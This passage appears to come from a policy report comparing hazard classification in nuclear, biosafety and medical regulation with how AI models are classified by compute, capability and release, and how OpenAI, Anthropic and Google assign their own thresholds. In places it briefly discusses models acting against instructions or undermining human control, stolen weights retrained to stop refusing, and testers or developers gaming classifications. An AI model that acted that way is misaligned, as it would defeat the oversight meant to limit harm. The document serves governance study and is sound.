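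A more detailed second stage considers what could happen in an accident without the safety controls. At this stage the contractor can adjust a threshold to fit the material's form. For example, the Category 3 threshold for phosphorus-32 assumes a volatile form, half of which would escape. If the facility keeps it as a solid or dissolved in water, the contractor may be able to justify assuming that only 1 percent would escape, which makes the threshold 50 times higher. The standard allows such downgrades, but it recommends rather than requires the opposite adjustment when conditions are worse than the thresholds assume.

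Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a contractor may not start up a new facility in Categories 1 to 3 until the Department of Energy has approved its safety basis, the documented analysis of its hazards and controls. The department's *Facility Safety* (2026) keeps officials responsible for this review and approval. But facilities below Category 3 are exempt from the safety-basis rules, and a facility placed there at the first stage of classification skips the second. As with Class I devices in Europe, a facility wrongly given a low enough class avoids the scrutiny that might have revealed the mistake.

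The criteria have also shifted. When the Department of Energy revised its nuclear safety rule in 2020, it considered letting contractors use its 1992 categorisation standard "or successor document". According to Exchange Monitor, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that advises the department but cannot give it orders, objected that a successor might not go through public rulemaking. The department dropped the phrase and, in *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020), promised a new rulemaking before any substantive change to the standard.

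However, two newer documents with different thresholds were already in use. The rule called for categories "consistent with" the 1992 standard, and the department took this to permit all three documents. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Review of DOE Nuclear Facility Hazard Categorization Standards* (2021) is most critical of the one written by the department's nuclear weapons agency. That document uses less cautious assumptions about how the lungs absorb radioactive particles, so its Category 2 thresholds are two to three times higher for several common materials. Under those thresholds, the store's total falls from 1.07 to 0.41, and the store drops to Category 3 with the same contents.

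The board also found a change that appears to have been accidental. The 1992 standard based its Category 3 thresholds on doses to individual organs as well as to the whole body, but its text mentioned only the whole body. Officials who later recalculated the thresholds followed the text, and the permitted quantities of many materials rose. A contractor who applied the new thresholds correctly could therefore end up in a lower category than before.

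The board also found no clear procedure for reopening a classification below Category 3. Facilities in Categories 2 and 3 have a set process for handling new information, but the lack of guidance for lower-rated facilities delayed the resolution of doubts about some at Hanford and Los Alamos.

The Department of Energy (2023) replied that there was no evidence that any contractor had under-categorised a facility by using the disputed values. It added that the weapons agency had since told contractors to use suitably cautious ones. This is only partly reassuring, because the department also said it was not trying to resolve the technical questions, and it left an evaluation of existing facilities for later. It did agree to write a single standard into the rule, although most existing facilities would keep their categories. In February 2026, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board still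 listed the 2020 rule as the latest version.

### Biosafety levels

US guidelines place microbes in four risk groups by the disease they cause, and a separate scale of four biosafety levels describes the protection a laboratory needs. The laboratory proposes a biosafety level for each project. For much genetic research, the institution's own biosafety committee must approve that level, and at least two of the committee's members must come from outside the institution.

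The biosafety level can vary with the work, even for the same microbe. During the Covid-19 pandemic, US health authorities advised Level 2 for routine diagnostic tests and Level 3 for growing the virus. But a laboratory cannot move a virus into a lower risk group by installing better safety cabinets. If a developer gave Model A a lower hazard class because of added safeguards, it would be merging two scales that biologists keep separate, one for the hazard of the microbe and one for the precautions used in handling it.

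### Which safeguards made a difference?

Approval before use does not explain why self-classification succeeded in some cases and failed in others, because several of the failures had been approved. The FAA certified the 737 MAX, supervisors approved the German banks' models and the FDA cleared the mesh. Approval gives an authority the chance to catch a mistake, but the authority cannot rely only on evidence that the maker has selected or may have misunderstood.

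If the Department of Energy had required a single set of thresholds, contractors could not have gained a lower category by switching to a document with different thresholds. But fixed criteria help little when a maker misjudges whether its product meets them. Boeing's criteria were stable, and it still chose the wrong class because it misjudged how pilots would react.

Independent data have the best record of revealing errors in self-classification. Default records revealed problems with the banks' estimates, and patients' injuries revealed problems with the mesh, but only after people had been harmed. The nuclear safety board could find its problem without waiting for an accident because the thresholds and the assumptions behind them were written down, so outsiders could recalculate them.

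The main evidence for a duty to reopen a classification is the 737 MAX, where a flight-control system kept its old hazard class after it was made much more powerful. The duty needs to cover the lowest classes too, because makers there face the fewest other checks. A right to reopen a classification is weaker than a duty, as the FDA's experience with surgical mesh suggests, since the agency took seven years to reclassify it.

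The four industries differ in too many ways to tell how much each safeguard contributes. We also can't tell from these cases how often makers get the class wrong, because investigators write far more about disasters than about correct classifications. Only the German study has a proper comparison group, and it shows that self-assessments lean towards the lower-cost answer when the maker gains from it. AI developers have a similar incentive, but their errors may be harder to detect. A bank makes thousands of loans and learns within a few years how many have failed, whereas Model A's developer might make one judgement about a rare catastrophe and get no feedback until it happened.

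## What should an AI model be classified by?

The FDA can classify a laser pointer by its power in milliwatts, but nobody has found a single measurement that can classify an AI model. Researchers and legislators have proposed at least six criteria, only some of which measure hazard: training compute, scores on general benchmarks, specific dangerous capabilities, a tendency to act against instructions, the number of users and the form of release.

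A sound criterion should put two equally hazardous models in the same class. Suppose a rival company pays for access to Model A and uses it to generate 2 trillion tokens of worked answers. The rival adds 8 trillion tokens of other text and trains Model B, which has only 20 billion parameters but also completes 14 of the 20 hacking exercises. This is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. Model A's developer runs it on its own servers and sells access to 50,000 businesses. Model B's developer publishes its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone can download and run it.

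| Criterion | What it measures | When the answer is available | Who can check it | Same class for Models A and B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic used in training | Shortly before the main training run | The developer and, in part, whoever rents out the chips | No |
| General benchmarks | Broad ability in subjects such as maths and programming | After training | Anyone with access to the model | Yes, if they score alike |
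| Dangerous capabilities | Ability to cause or help with a particular severe harm | After training | Specialists, often with the developer's help | Yes |
| Tendency to act against instructions | How the model behaves when nobody asks it to do harm | After training, and again after any retraining | The developer and outside testers | Not necessarily |
| Number of users | Exposure | After release | The developer, or nobody if people run their own copies | No |
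| Form of release | Who controls access to the model | When the developer decides how to release it | Anyone | No |

### Training compute

Training compute is popular because a regulator can learn it early and check it roughly. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, describe two ways to estimate it. One uses the model's design:

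training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For Model A this gives 6 × 500 billion × 15 trillion, or 4.5 × 10^25 operations. The other uses the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of a chip × training time × share of peak speed achieved

Suppose Model A's developer ran 20,000 chips for 65 days, each at 40 percent of its peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. The chips would have done about 4.5 × 10^25 operations, which matches the first estimate. Across 23 pairs of real estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is tolerable when regulators set thresholds a factor of ten apart. A developer that wanted to understate its compute would have to falsify both estimates consistently, and the company that rents out the chips could check the second without seeing the model.

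The developer also knows the figure early. Erben and colleagues estimate that one to three weeks before the main training run, a developer can be sure that it will cross a threshold, because such expensive runs are planned in advance.

But compute gets the two models wrong. Model B took only 1.2 × 10^24 operations to train, so it falls below 10^25, the level above which EU law presumes that a model belongs in its upper class. A regulator could try to count Model A's contribution as well:

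| What the regulator counts | Model B's total |
|---|---|
| Model B's own training | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Also the computing Model A used to write the 2 trillion tokens | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| Also Model A's own training | 4.8 × 10^25 |

Erben and colleagues would use the lowest total, because the rival could reuse Model A's text to train other models. They would use the middle total if Model A had instead supplied its probabilities for each next word during Model B's training. The AI Act's preamble supports the middle total, because it lists the generation of synthetic data among the activities that count. The lowest and middle totals leave Model B below the line, and only the highest, which includes Model A's whole training, puts it above. But a rule that counted all of that training would also put a tiny model above the line if it had learned from Model A to sort email. It would be hard to enforce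 too, because inspectors can't easily tell which model wrote a text.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four loopholes in compute thresholds. Developers can distill, fine-tune or expand an existing model, or they can spend more computing on each answer once the model is in use. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that all the thresholds it reviews count training compute and that none imposes a duty based on computing at the time of use. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that a model's abilities depend heavily on its tools, such as web search or a place to run code.

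A small amount of extra training can also make a model more capable. In one example from Erben and colleagues, a late training step took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original model's training compute. It raised the average test score only from 58.2 to 61.2, but they warn that similar techniques can improve particular skills much more, including ones relevant to severe harm. The think tank CERRE (2025) expects compute to quickly become a poor proxy for risk as distillation and small specialised models improve.

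### Ability and tendency

General benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions and tasks, would group Models A and B together if the two scored alike, regardless of what each cost to train. But a high score can reflect narrow ability. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which extra training, using about 2 percent of the original compute, raised a small model's score on a standard maths benchmark from 45 to 68 percent. Small models still seemed less flexible than large ones across different subjects. A real Model B would probably match Model A at some things and fall behind at others, but the problem would be serious even if it matched Model A only at hacking.

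Benchmark scores are also indirect evidence of harm. Wang and colleagues point out that benchmark tasks often don't resemble what people do with models. A developer that wanted a low class could run the tests carelessly and report a poor result, although this would make its model look bad to customers.

Tests of dangerous capabilities come closest to measuring hazard itself. Testers might check whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, break into a network or carry out AI research without supervision. Easy tests, however, can only rule a hazard out. A model that fails a basic virology exam is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory, but a pass doesn't show that it could guide a novice through the practical work. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, judges existing tests inadequate and wants harder ones that can confirm serious risks as well as rule them out.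 Until testers have them, many capable models will pass the easy tests without being shown to be dangerous, and their class will depend on how cautious the rules are.

*DeepMind model evaluation for extreme risks*, an online post about the 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues, distinguishes what a model can do from its tendency to use those abilities for harm. For example, Model A might stop when a user tells it to leave a server alone, while Model B, whose developer spent less on training it to obey such instructions, might continue. Tests of this tendency have to cover many situations, because a model that obeys in one may not obey in another.

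Good behaviour shouldn't lower Model A's class, because a criminal supplies the bad intention and may even prefer an obedient model. But bad behaviour is a good reason to raise a model's class, because the model could then cause harm even without a criminal using it.

### Users and release

The number of users can matter a great deal for some harms. Suppose a model is slightly biased against job applicants from one region. If one employer uses it, those applicants can look for work elsewhere, but if most employers use it, they face the same bias in most of their applications. *General-purpose AI model reach as criterion for systemic risk*, another study for the Commission's research centre, proposes measuring reach because wide use can cause such harms whether or not a model is among the most capable.

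Reach is the wrong basis for classifying a model's hacking or weapons hazard. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that, under EU law, authorities presume a model has a large market impact once it is available to 10,000 registered business users. Model A has 50,000, but Model B may have none because people can download a copy without registering. A criterion based on registered users would therefore put Model B in the lower class, even though nobody can monitor it.

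Classifying by form of release would have the opposite effect and put Model B higher, because its developer can't withdraw the copies or see what people do with them. This difference does affect risk, and the preamble to the EU AI Act allows thresholds to take account of how a provider will place a model on the market. But the two models can do the same things, and Model A would become as available as Model B if someone stole its weights and published them. It makes more sense to attach extra duties to open release than to treat it as evidence that a model is more capable.

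### Should the class count the safeguards?

Suppose Model A's developer trains it to refuse hacking requests and adds a filter that blocks suspicious ones. The model completes 3 of the 20 exercises with these safeguards and 14 without them. If the upper class begins at 10 exercises, the model's class depends on whether it is tested with the safeguards.

Classifying the model as released gives developers a reason to build good safeguards. Outsiders can also check the class more easily, because they can test the product that customers use. But the class would be only as stable as the safeguards. If someone published a way around the filter, Model A would belong in the upper class the next day, although the model itself had not changed. Testers could also reach a lower class by trying less hard to get past the refusals.

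The effect on security is worse. If safeguards lowered a model's class, the developer could probably protect the weights less carefully. But a thief who copied the weights would leave the filter behind and could then retrain the model to stop refusing. Anderljung and colleagues recommended in 2023 that developers instead assess a model first and use the result to decide which safeguards it needs.

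If the rules require testing without safeguards, a developer can lower a model's class only by making the model less capable of harm, for example by leaving dangerous biology papers out of its training data. The class also stays the same when a filter breaks or improves. Models A and B get the same class under these rules, but testing them as released would put them in different classes because anyone who downloads Model B can try to remove its refusals.

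This approach has two drawbacks. Outsiders need a special version of Model A that only its developer can supply, and developers may see little point in spending money on safeguards that never lower the class. Rule-makers could address the second drawback by rating hazard and precautions on separate scales, as biologists do. Model A would stay in the upper class, but its developer could meet some of that class's duties by showing that the safeguards work.

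### Grades for a model's answers

Some benchmarks sort a model's answers into "hazard categories", which are easy to confuse with hazard classes for the model. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents one such benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. It has 12 categories, such as violent crimes, privacy, hate and indiscriminate weapons. The official test sends a chatbot 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each category. A group of other AI models judges whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules, and the chatbot receives a grade from Poor to Excellent.

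Under Ghosh and colleagues' grading system, a model could earn a high grade for refusing to help hackers without becoming any less able to hack. A weak chatbot that gave useless hacking instructions could get a Poor grade although it endangered nobody. In the category for medical, legal, financial and election advice, the evaluators check whether an answer has a disclaimer, but not whether the advice is true. Ghosh and colleagues state that they did not develop the categories to assess the risk of actual harm. The grades can help a bank choose a customer-service chatbot, but a regulator shouldn't use them to decide how securely a developer must store a model's weights.

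*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) catalogues things that can go wrong with general-purpose AI models and ways to manage them. Engineers can use it as a checklist to avoid overlooking dangers, but it doesn't classify models or rank the dangers by importance.

### One level or a profile?

Ghosh and colleagues report an overall grade for non-experts and a grade in each category for specialists. Rule-makers also have to choose between giving a model one overall hazard class and giving it a class for each harm. Suppose they grade Model A from 1 to 4 on each of three harms, and it gets 4 for cyber attacks, 1 for biological weapons and 2 for autonomous AI research. The average is 2.3, which hides the model's top grade for cyber attacks.

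Using the highest grade avoids this, but Model A then looks like a level 4 model in general, and its developer may have to pay for biological precautions that the model doesn't need. If an update later raises the biological grade from 1 to 4, the overall level stays at 4, so a rule that requires action only when the overall level changes wouldn't apply.

Classifying a model by a single level would lose little information if models that were good at one thing were equally good at everything else. Researchers disagree about how true this is. The *ADELE technical blog* describes three statistical studies of language models' test scores, which found one, two and three underlying abilities respectively. It attributes the disagreement mainly to the choice of models and to benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task.

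The case for classifying a model by a profile of its abilities is clearest for specialised models. ESM3, a protein-biology model, took about 10^24 operations to train, roughly as many as Model B. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues that ESM3 could help with certain steps towards a biological weapon. ESM3 can't hack computers or draft contracts, so it would appear harmless if these abilities were averaged into one score.

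For hazard, the separate classifications in chemical law are a better precedent than a combined score. A combined score can suit other questions. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, for example, merges results from several areas of thinking into one measure to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

Profiles have weaknesses too. Each harm needs its own tests, experts and threshold, which is expensive. Separate grades can also miss combinations of abilities, such as moderate hacking skill in a model that can work alone for days. A profile has no grade for a harm that nobody has listed yet, just as chemical law long had no class for endocrine disruptors. Regulators could use a measure of general ability alongside the profile to at least identify models that need closer examination.

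### Compute first, capability second

Many proposals use compute to decide which models to test, and capability to set the class. This saves effort because dangerous-capability tests take time and expertise, and most models are clearly too weak to need them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) argues that a compute threshold should not be an end in itself and needs a mechanism for updating. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also considers compute most useful as an initial measure.

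*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, and the four that specify thresholds differ widely. The strictest would prohibit training above 10^24 operations, which would rule out even Model B. The two most permissive would prohibit training only above 10^27 operations and require licensing or monitoring from 10^25, so Model A would face some oversight but Model B would not.

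A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Erben and colleagues would raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 and want to use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If the forecast is right, the higher threshold would still cover at least four times that many.

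They also suggest a line that moves, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the line would be 5 × 10^25, and Model A would fall just below it. This keeps the regulator's workload manageable, but Model A would have left the group because another company trained something bigger, even though Model A was as dangerous as before. A regulator can use a moving line to decide which new models to test first, but shouldn't use it to remove a model from a class it has already been placed in.

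A more basic weakness of any first filter is that nobody tests the models it lets through. *The Closing Window* (2026) observes that training thresholds work only if models below them remain harmless. Model B is below the threshold but not harmless, so it goes untested, like a medical device wrongly placed in Class I.

Regulators can add other triggers for testing. Erben and colleagues would investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, which should catch Model B. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend expensive safety tests for models that exceed a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk fields. A cheap general benchmark could show which models exceed the threshold, and the test for high-risk fields might catch a specialised model such as ESM3. Legislators could also require developers to test any model trained mainly on data from a model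 in an upper class, but this would work only if developers honestly reported the sources of their training data.

Wang and colleagues raise a different objection to making capability the final test, arguing that testing a model by itself leaves out the people, tools and organisations that determine whether it causes harm. Their argument is persuasive for harms such as bad legal advice, which depend on whether a lawyer checks the work. It is weaker for hacking, because a regulator can't know in advance who the attackers will be or how they will work.

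Capability results also come late. By the time testers have them, the developer's employees may already be using the model, and a thief could have copied it. Of the six criteria, only compute gives advance warning of a capable model, and that warning is rough. A duty that must begin before training, such as securing the servers, must therefore depend on compute or on the developer's forecast of the model's capabilities.

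## What classes do developers use, and how do they assign them?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train some of the most capable AI models, each classify their own models by dangerous capability. Each has published a safety framework that sets capability thresholds for a few severe harms and describes what the company will do when a model crosses one. Unless a law requires otherwise, the company makes all five decisions involved in classifying a hazard.

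### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

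In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with a basic technical background. OpenAI measures the help against the tools available in 2021. If it compared each model only with the one before, a series of small improvements could produce a dangerous model without any single step looking large. A model is Critical in biology if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological weapon through connected laboratory equipment without human help.

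Under its framework, OpenAI must have security controls while it develops a model classed as High in biology, and safeguards against misuse before it releases one. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development. The framework doesn't specify those safeguards, and it commits OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified them.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, objects that OpenAI says little about how sure it must be that its safeguards work. It adds that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model acts against its developer's intentions. A model rated High only in self-improvement needs tighter security, but the table of duties requires no protection against sabotage by the model itself.

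OpenAI tracks a harm this closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion didn't meet these conditions, so OpenAI dropped it from the framework in 2025. The company also moved nuclear weapons to a list of research topics, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information. Requiring a harm to be measurable is practical, but it leaves harms that nobody knows how to test for without a class, however likely they are.

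### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top universities, could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.

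Another threshold concerns automated research, which for now Anthropic applies to AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also crosses it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In Anthropic's example of doubling, if better algorithms and more computing would normally improve AI ninefold in a year, a doubled rate would improve it 81-fold, because two years of progress (9 × 9) would fit into one.

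This definition leaves out a case that might worry people. Suppose AI tools double the speed of research while a chip shortage halves it. The overall pace stays the same, so the second test isn't met, even though AI contributes as much as in Anthropic's example. Anthropic settled this point in July 2026, reasoning that such a trend might continue rather than accelerate. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

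Anthropic's remaining threshold covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and it depends on use as well as ability. A model crosses it if people rely on it heavily, give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and could plausibly suffer sabotage with catastrophic consequences. The same model could cross this threshold in a laboratory that lets it train its successors but not in one that doesn't.

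Crossing a threshold changes Anthropic's duties less than one might expect. At CB-1 the company promises to maintain its "ASL-3" protections, which include filters on dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass them, and measures against theft of the weights. At CB-2 it promises to apply protections at least as strong to more uses and to send policymakers recommendations for detecting the threat. It separately recommends that all developers protect such models against even well-resourced attackers, but it doesn't commit to doing so alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That is a serious argument against pausing alone, but Anthropic remains free to release a model without all the safeguards it believes the industry needs.

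### Google's critical capability levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research. In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels, including one for models whose help with weapons could lead to significant but not severe harm.

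A model reaches Google's critical level for weapons if it "provides low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and so adds expected harm on a severe scale. Uplift means helping people do more than they could without generative AI. Expected harm depends on both the likelihood and the severity of an attack, so Google's staff must in effect estimate how many people would attempt one. The level is therefore partly a judgement about risk, although Google assesses it before accounting for safeguards.

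Google recommends a security level for each critical level, on a scale that the research institute RAND devised for protecting model weights. It recommends "2+" for weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation, 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and 4 for one that can fully automate any of Google's AI research teams. Google can accept weaker security if it considers that security adequate, for instance because it matches rivals' security for similar models.

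All three companies assess a model's capabilities separately from its precautions, so a new filter can make a release acceptable but doesn't lower the model's class.

### The same ability in different classes

The table applies each framework to the same five abilities. It summarizes the duties, and a real classification would need more than one line of evidence.

| What the model can do | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
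|---|---|---|---|
| Help science graduates make a known biological weapon | High: security controls, and misuse safeguards before release | CB-1: maintain ASL-3 protections | CBRN uplift level 1, if expected harm is severe: security level 2+, and a written safety case before release |
| Replace a leading specialist in a well-funded team designing a new pandemic agent | Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | CB-2: protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more uses | Possibly none, since the level concerns low- to medium-resourced actors |
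| Find unknown software flaws and exploit them, as Model A can | High if it automates this for flaws that matter in practice; Critical if it works unaided on many well-defended critical systems | No threshold for hacking | Cyber uplift level 1, if expected harm is severe: security level 2+, and a safety case before release |
| Change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings | No class | No class | Harmful manipulation level 1, if expected harm is severe: security level 2+, and a safety case before release |
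| Triple the speed of AI progress | At least High: security controls. Critical requires a fivefold speed-up lasting several months, or a superhuman research agent | Automated research threshold, if further acceleration seems likely: ambitious security projects and logs of all critical development work | Research acceleration level 1: security level 3, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |

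The companies differ most in the second row, where OpenAI would have to stop developing the model, Anthropic could continue with broader protections, and Google might not have a level for it. In the third row, Anthropic hasn't committed to do anything when a model reaches a given level of hacking ability, though it can still discuss hacking in its published reports.

Unlike chemical suppliers, AI developers have no shared table of categories. If OpenAI calls one model High and Anthropic says another has reached CB-1, a regulator can't tell from those labels which is more dangerous.

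Meta and xAI, two of the twelve companies listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by the evaluation organisation METR, each define their limits in another way. Meta's 2025 framework reserved its top class for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack, so a model could avoid that class if other tools offered the same help. xAI's 2025 framework set a limit on how the finished product behaves. xAI would release a model if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. Model A could pass that test by refusing those questions and still be able to hack.

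### From the first tests to the decision

If Model A's developer followed these procedures, it would begin with quick tests meant to give early warning. OpenAI uses automated tests and decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level to catch models that might reach it before the next full assessment.

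If the alert threshold for hacking were 12 of 20 exercises, Model A's score of 14 would trigger an alert. Google would then study how close the model was to the critical level and draw up a response plan. If Google judged that the model was still far from that level and the risks were acceptable, the plan could include raising the alert threshold. That makes sense when a test proves too easy, but it also allows a company to respond to an alert by making the next one harder to trigger.

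In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance because its most accurate tests kept changing. It says it cannot yet describe in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It can adopt a better test immediately, but outsiders can't check whether it chose the test before or after seeing the result.

OpenAI then runs fuller tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, using the model's most capable settings and the best available supporting software. Its testers would therefore count the 14 exercises that Model A completes without safeguards, not the 3 it completes with them. OpenAI treats even this result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people may later find ways to make it perform better. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, can also request "deep dives", such as laboratory studies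 or attempts by human experts to misuse the model.

Outside testers may take part, but the companies largely decide when. OpenAI uses them if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. Google involves outside experts "as needed". Anthropic must obtain an outside review of its risk report, a regular publication on the dangers of its models, if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. It must also obtain a review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from Anthropic's board, requests one. The reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Its chief executive has normally approved the report by then, but Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

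At OpenAI, staff then compile the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for more research. It considers all the evidence, so a high test score alone doesn't settle the class. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group also reviews a second report, on safeguards, and advises whether the model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees its decisions.

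OpenAI has since added checks between stages. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. But it says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations.

Anthropic gives the final decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The board and the trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on arguing that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" and doesn't name an officer or committee.

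### What outsiders can see

Developers usually publish the outcome in a system card, a document released with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of testing, the evaluations in each category and its reasons for releasing the model, though it may redact or summarise them. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also analyse some models that only its employees use, within 30 days of deciding that they pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. Google makes a weaker commitment: it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, and it may consider telling other organisations.

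Outsiders can therefore read the criteria, some of the test results and usually the final class, but they see much less of how the company got from the results to the class. OpenAI's list of promised disclosures doesn't include the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so the public might never learn if the leadership overruled the group. Outsiders couldn't recalculate Model A's class as they could a nuclear facility's category, because the class would depend on a judgement about evidence that is partly private.

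Employees can see more. Those at OpenAI may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and Anthropic must show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 staff. It also lets employees report suspected breaches anonymously and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These rules are valuable, but they depend on employees being willing to challenge their employer.

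Outsiders can struggle to find out who at a developer classifies its models. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### When the evidence cannot rule a class out

A company must also decide what to do when its tests are inconclusive. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was the threshold for High, but it treated the agent as High and applied the corresponding safeguards.

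This was precautionary classification, and the choice of whether to classify this way matters more than a few points on a test. Suppose OpenAI's experts thought there was a 30 percent chance that a model had crossed the threshold for High. They would classify it as High if the rule were to do so unless they could rule out a crossing, but not if the rule required that the model had probably crossed.

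OpenAI's framework permits the cautious rule but doesn't clearly require it. The Safety Advisory Group uses "holistic judgment", and OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding. The company applied similar caution to hacking in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

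In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, so it had to apply the protections for known weapons but not the wider ones for new weapons. To reach CB-2, a model must be able to stand in for a leading specialist, which is hard to prove or disprove. A finding that a model has not reached CB-2 is therefore weaker than a finding that it could not, and readers need to know which one a company means. Anthropic's 2024 policy required it to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold. The current policy calls for Anthropic to discuss whether it believes a model has crossed the threshold, so a doubtful case can more easily stay in the lower class.

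Under Google's definition, a model reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness if its abilities mean that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Uncertainty is therefore enough to place a model in this class, and nobody has to decide afterwards whether to be cautious. Google's definitions of the critical levels for weapons and hacking have no such wording.

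Assigning a class as a precaution makes the class less informative. OpenAI's High label can mean that a model has passed the threshold, or only that nobody could show it hadn't. The required safeguards are the same in both cases, but people who use the labels to track what models can do can misread them. Developers could avoid this confusion by publishing the reason alongside the class.

### How specific are the frameworks?

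In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and reduces risks, and who is responsible. The researchers explained each of the 780 scores in writing.

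Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so the low scores don't just reflect an impossible standard.

Risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds, is the part of the study most relevant to hazard classes. The median score on it was 17 percent, and the companies' best practices combined reached only 39 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. With such a threshold, Model A's developer could decide, after seeing the 14 exercises, that the harm would not be severe enough to meet it.

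Most companies also scored near zero on finding risks that nobody had identified before. They choose a few risk categories in advance and test for those. Some companies measure their risk against that of competitors, which could let standards decline across the whole industry. OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival, which would slow such a decline but not stop it.

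Companies also scored poorly on oversight. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent on that criterion because it describes the role in detail.

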